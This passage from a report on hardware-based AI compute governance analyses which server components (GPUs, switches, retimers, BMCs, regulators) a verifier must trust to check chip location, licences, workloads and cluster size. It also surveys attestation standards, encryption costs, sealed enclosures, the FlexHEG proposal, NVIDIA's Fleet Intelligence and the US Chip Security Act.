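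| PCIe switch | No: can only delay or drop the reply | No: cannot sign for a GPU | No: can only block the licence | Yes: can alter commands | Yes: can connect an undeclared adapter |
| Retimer | No: can only delay or drop the reply | No: cannot sign for a GPU | No: can only block the licence | Perhaps: a substitute could alter commands | Perhaps: its firmware may hold a speed limit |
| CPLD | No: cannot sign for a GPU | No: cannot sign for a GPU | Perhaps: could start the GPU from older firmware | Perhaps: could start a part from unchecked firmware | Perhaps: could start the BMC from unchecked firmware |
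| Voltage regulator | Perhaps: faults could expose the GPU's key | Perhaps: faults could expose the GPU's key | Perhaps: faults could defeat the firmware check | Perhaps: faults could expose a signing key | Perhaps: faults could defeat a firmware check |
| Memory module | No: plays no part in the reply | No: plays no part in the reply | No: the GPU has its own memory | Perhaps: could falsify the CPU's evidence | Perhaps: could undermine limits on the CPU's software |

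A scheme that checks the location or number of chips needs to trust at most two of the ten components, the GPU and perhaps its voltage regulator. One that enforces a licence needs to trust up to four. One that checks the workload or the size of the cluster may need to trust all ten, because both concern the traffic between chips as well as the chips themselves.

To check location, the verifier can use the timing test from the section on genuine parts, where extra delay can only make the GPU seem farther away. A GPU in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds longer to answer a server in Singapore than a GPU next to that server. If the normal signing time varies by only a few milliseconds, the verifier can tell the two cities apart.

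Replies signed with different keys prove only that a buyer has at least as many chips as there are keys. That is enough for an exporter checking whether the buyer has resold any, but enforcing a limit on computing power requires knowing the maximum number of chips the buyer could have, which takes sales records and inspections.

A licence works differently because blocking its renewal hurts the owner. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that would stop a GPU unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed its authorisation. The "No" entries in that column depend on licences that expire by themselves, which requires the GPU to have a clock that the owner can't set back. If the GPU instead ran until it received an order to stop, any of the CPU, the adapter, the PCIe switch or a retimer on the route could keep it running by dropping the order.

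The manufacturer belongs to every column too, since it certifies the keys and signs the firmware.

### Giving more parts a root of trust

One way to narrow the gap between what a scheme must trust and what it can verify is to make more parts attest. A PCIe switch with a root of trust stays in the trusted set, but the verifier can check its firmware. Version 1.1 of the Open Compute Project's attestation specification requires each attesting device to have an immutable hardware root of trust and a unique identity key. The device must also run only signed firmware and sign its answers to challenges, which is optional in SPDM.

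Several of its rules address tricks described in earlier sections. If a fuse or pin setting opens a debugging port, a mechanism built purely in hardware must record this in the evidence. A device that resets must notify the platform, which then repeats the whole attestation in case the part restarted with different firmware. This rule offers less protection in a governed system, because the owner runs the platform that receives the notice. An optional counter of secure starts, included in the signed evidence, would help an outside verifier more, although some devices restart during normal power saving, which would inflate the count.

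The specification also suggests measuring a flash chip's factory-set serial number, so that the evidence changes if somebody replaces the chip. This would catch a simple replacement, but not a CPLD that switches between two flash chips.

The inventory should list every security-relevant device, whether or not the device can attest. But the Open Compute Project lets each implementer decide whether to admit devices that can't, so a server full of unattested retimers and CPLDs could follow the specification if the implementer's policy admits them. The Project also warns that a device with replaceable firmware may falsely appear to be one whose firmware never changes. A governance scheme would have to turn the implementer's choice into a rule, with a named exemption for each part it accepts that can't attest.

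Two other options suit an owner better than a verifier. The first is to accept a device on first use and compare later measurements with the initial ones, but this comparison is worthless if the owner altered the device beforehand. The specification also lets an owner replace the manufacturer's certificate chain with its own. If the device has no room for both chains, it must go back to the manufacturer to have the original restored.

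With Caliptra, the open design for an internal root of trust, chipmakers would not have to design their own. It would add little to a GPU that already attests, but much more to a retimer, a PCIe switch or a drive. The verifier needs to know whether each product contains Caliptra, which the chipmaker could say in the statement of conformance that the Open Compute Project requires. The names of Caliptra's founders are poor evidence of adoption, because each founder makes or buys many chips, and Lattice's demonstration with several Caliptra devices doesn't show which servers contain them.

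OpenPRoT is open firmware for an external security chip that sits beside the server's other parts. OpenPRoT's *SPDM* requires the firmware to follow the Open Compute Project's version 1.1, but leaves encrypted sessions optional. A chip that runs it can answer an outside verifier, request evidence from other parts and judge that evidence itself, without a network connection. The company that assembles the server can add plugins to interpret evidence from parts that use older formats. In a governed system, that company might be the owner, and a carelessly or dishonestly written plugin could approve anything. The verifier should therefore ask for the original evidence and a measurement of the plugins.

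OpenPRoT leaves the security chip's hardware to the chip's manufacturer, so the same firmware could run on a strong or a weak root of trust. As with Caliptra, publication of the design does not prove that anyone uses it, so a verifier would want the model numbers of boards that ship with it.

Like the link limits in the previous section, new roots of trust would take years to reach most chips. Each root also adds firmware, keys and certificates, any of which can have flaws. Even if every declared part can attest, the evidence does not cover an undeclared adapter.

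### Encrypting past the untrusted parts

Encrypting traffic between chips can remove the need to trust the parts it passes through, even if those parts don't attest. PCIe IDE does this for PCIe links, but a cluster needs the same protection on NVLink and on the network between servers, and the endpoints must refuse unencrypted traffic.

Petrie and Aarne describe how such a cluster could form. The owner declares which devices will send data to which. A trusted processor at each device reads this plan and obtains the public keys of its intended recipients, either from a local list or from an outside authority that approves the request. It generates a random session key, encrypts a copy for each recipient and sends the copies. Each recipient decrypts its copy, optionally checks that the sender is approved, and loads the key into its encryption hardware. A device without the key can't read the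 traffic, even if a switch delivers it.

If the GPUs enforced this, the NVLink switch, network adapter, PCIe switch and retimer would drop out of both the workload and cluster-size columns, reducing each from ten parts to six. The verifier would also no longer need the BMC's inventory to check cluster size, since an undeclared adapter would receive nothing it could use. The BMC and the CPLD would still have to be trusted if they could start the GPU from an older release without the rule. So would the CPU, unless the scheme also restricted where its software could send data.

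Encryption doesn't remove the need to trust a switch that computes on the data it carries. NVIDIA's SHARP, for example, adds up results inside network switches so that GPUs have less to send. Such a switch has to decrypt the traffic, so Petrie and Aarne would give it the same trusted hardware as the other endpoints. An owner could instead turn the feature off and accept slower training.

They estimate the cost of encryption on an H100 at about 75 operations per byte, for a chip capable of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second:

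share of computing = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

The estimated loss is about 0.5 per cent for PCIe traffic at 128 GB/s, 3 per cent for NVLink at 900 GB/s and 11 per cent for traffic to the GPU's own memory at 3,000 GB/s. The estimate includes only arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid measured a larger loss in training on the newer B200, probably because delays matter as well. Dedicated encryption circuits could reduce the loss, but they would have to be built into the chip from the start.

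The scheme fails if an endpoint is compromised. Training often sends the same data to many GPUs, so the protocol gives each sender one key that all its recipients share. Anyone who extracts that key from one recipient can read the sender's traffic and impersonate the sender to the others. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a hash of what they have sent, which would expose the impersonation but not undo the leak.

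### Seals, inspections and meters

A sealed enclosure protects parts that can neither attest nor encrypt. If a voltage regulator is inside the seal, the owner can't easily replace it or attach a wire to its bus. The position of the seal matters as much as its strength, because a seal around only the GPU chip leaves the regulator outside.

Some enclosures only show that somebody has opened them. This is enough for claims about past use, provided an inspector checks the seal. An owner willing to be caught could still break the seal and keep using the GPU, so to enforce a licence, the enclosure would have to disable the chip before the owner could use it again. Petrie and Aarne describe a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when a tool cuts it, with a battery so that it works when the power is off. Cutting the mesh could trigger a voltage surge that destroys the chip, or small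 permanent circuit changes that stop it from starting.

A false alarm would then destroy working hardware. If each enclosure held one GPU and one enclosure in a thousand triggered by mistake each year, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would lose ten a year. Cooling is a harder engineering problem, because a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts and the air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without leaving an opening for a probe.

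Comparable protection exists for much smaller devices. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, four security processors from IBM and Private Machines had the highest physical security rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, although an older IBM model had been broken. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. If that cost is high, the enclosures still prevent an owner from altering thousands of machines cheaply.

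Larger enclosures are easier to design but harder to maintain. If one per cent of GPUs fail each month, a sealed server with eight GPUs has about an 8 per cent chance of at least one failure each month, and a sealed rack with 72 has about a 50 per cent chance. Opening the rack for every repair would undermine the seal. The owner could instead include spare GPUs and leave broken ones in place. This works better in a rack where every GPU connects to central switches than in a grid, where a failed GPU blocks a route its neighbours use.

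Inspections need no new hardware in the server. If tracing a cable takes five minutes, the sample of 300 cables described in the section on network adapters would take 25 hours, or under two working days for two inspectors. Their findings may be out of date by the next morning. Petrie and Aarne point to continuous video and tamper-evident seals, which inspectors already use to monitor nuclear materials. Most data centres already have cameras, but the verifier would have to control the recordings.

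An inspector's electricity meter works continuously and doesn't depend on any part of the server. It detects large deceptions better than small ones. 10,000 GPUs draw 12.5 megawatts, so a meter accurate to one per cent could miss 125 kilowatts, enough for twelve more servers. The owner could also move power from cooling to computing, so the verifier would need separate readings for each. Petrie and Aarne add that detailed power readings can help identify the type of workload, and one prototype already uses them. Such readings could show that a server was training when its owner had declared it idle, but they would be unlikely to identify the model.

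A network meter at the edge of the building could count the traffic without decrypting it. It would be most useful for detecting a connection to a hidden cluster elsewhere, if the inspector found every cable and radio link leaving the site. It would miss a hidden server next to the declared one, but the electricity meter would help detect that.

### FlexHEG's processor and enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), combines evidence, encryption and a seal. A small "guarantee processor" would monitor an accelerator, check its use against agreed rules and sign a certificate that reveals the result of the check but not the owner's model. A secure enclosure would protect the processor and its connections. Changing the rules later would require the approval of parties named in advance.

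The guarantee processor could go in several places, each with a different effect on the trusted set.

| Place | Data within reach | Who could add it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | The chip's internal state and memory | The chip's manufacturer | Outsiders can't easily audit a proprietary chip |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | The stored model and intermediate results | The memory's manufacturer | Current memory has little or no programmable logic |
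| Network adapter | Traffic to other servers, and possibly GPU memory | Another company, by replacing the adapter | NVLink traffic doesn't pass through it |
| Management module | Power readings, and possibly GPU memory | Another company, by replacing the module | It is off the main data path |

The checks would be hardest to tamper with on the AI chip itself. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, including one with access to the memory controllers, so NVIDIA might be able to add the checks through a firmware update. Checks on the memory chips would work with several brands of accelerator and could save snapshots for auditors, but the memory chips would first need processors of their own.

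Petrie and Aarne favour the network adapter for a design that other companies could fit to existing machines. They call a component on the main data path an interlock. If all data had to pass through it, the interlock could encrypt the traffic and control which machines exchanged keys. The verifier could then treat the accelerator as a black box, because a GPU with compromised firmware still couldn't reach an unapproved machine.

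In an NVL72 rack, data can leave a GPU through NVLink as well as through the adapter. NVLink carries far more data than the adapter and connects the GPU to other compute trays, so the enclosure would have to surround the whole rack for the adapters to be the only exits. In an enclosure that large, at least one GPU is likely to fail each month. A smaller enclosure would need an interlock on NVLink itself, which would have to run at seven times the speed of the PCIe connection and would probably require NVIDIA's help.

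If the processor reads GPU memory through the adapter or a spare PCIe slot, the data may pass through several other components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify it. When they wrote, NVIDIA's confidential mode also blocked other companies' devices from accessing GPU memory this way.

The processor would need about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's capacity to repeat the work of one of the GPU's 192 computing units. Petrie and Aarne suggest a rough limit on added cost of 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, or 5 per cent where regulations require the system. On a $400,000 server, that would be $4,000 to $8,000, or $20,000 under regulation. These limits and their aim of large-scale deployment by 2027 are design targets, and nobody has yet shown a complete system at that price.

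### Objections to built-in controls

Every GPU entry in the table above depends on keys that the manufacturer certifies. If NVIDIA certified a key held outside any GPU, whoever held it could pose as a GPU that didn't exist. The Open Compute Project allows manufacturers to generate identity keys on outside equipment and inject them into devices, though it recommends that devices generate their own. Manufacturers must report which method they used, and a verifier should accept only keys that never existed outside the chip.

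An American agency checking American exports may be content to rely on NVIDIA, but a Chinese agency under a treaty would have less reason to. To address this, Petrie and Aarne propose letting each party monitor manufacturing and publish its own list of device keys, so that anyone can compare the lists. The parties could also scan randomly chosen guarantee processors and check them against the public design. These measures could work for new hardware, but they can't establish how a manufacturer handled the keys in chips it sold years ago.

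Critics can also object that a guarantee processor gives attackers a new target. A processor that reads GPU memory could leak a model, and one that can disable GPUs could shut down a data centre. Petrie and Aarne would keep the processor small and open to audit, and might install three from different manufacturers that vote on each action. They concede that more processors create more chances for sabotage. They also suggest using FPGAs, whose configuration outsiders can inspect, but Starbleed and JustSTART show that an FPGA may not run the configuration that outsiders approved.

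The objection is strongest against the licence, which needs a way to stop the chip, unlike checks on location, number and past workloads. A server already has a BMC that can reset and reprogram its parts. A well-protected processor that took over some of those powers could reduce the attack surface, but one added alongside the BMC would increase it.

In December 2025, NVIDIA similarly offered customers optional location software and confirmed to Wccftech that it had no kill switch. But in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to install the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. The software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, and NVIDIA plans physical inspections after delivery.

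### What location software can establish

There is a good case that checks on individual chips are enough if the aim is only to catch smugglers. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that location checks would fill a gap in enforcement, and cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips into China in three months. The table also supports the case for chip checks. An agency that only wants to know whether exported GPUs are still in the approved country needs their signed replies and a trustworthy clock, and can ignore the retimers and switches.

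NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service provides part of this. NVIDIA says its open-source agent runs on the server and reads data from the GPUs, CPU and network but can't change settings. The agent collects signed measurements from each GPU and sends them to NVIDIA, which compares them with reference values daily or on request. This attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper, so for an H100 the service has only the agent's unsigned readings.

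The software estimates location from GPU data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Whether the owner could falsify the estimate depends on who measures the delay. If NVIDIA's server times a reply that the GPU signs, the host can only make the GPU seem further away. If the agent measures and reports the delay, an owner who controls the host can make it report any number, so the scheme must also trust the CPU and its software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not said when the new requirement will start or how it will check locations in audits.

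US law may soon require checks of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. A draft from July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed timed replies to a trusted landmark server among the acceptable methods. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the 2026 version didn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and existing security practices could count toward compliance.

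By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, but Congress had not yet passed it. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

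The choice between those two mechanisms could greatly affect which components the scheme must trust. A timed, signed reply from each GPU would keep the trusted set small. "Inventory monitoring" could mean a count of GPU keys, which is nearly as strong, or a spreadsheet of serial numbers that the owner fills in. The Commerce Department would have to settle this in its rules, and under the March version it could also grant exemptions.

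Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using a GPU. A Chinese developer can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without importing any chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim Commerce rule of 16 November that addresses such rentals. Enforcing it depends on the cloud company's customer records, which no component in the server can attest.
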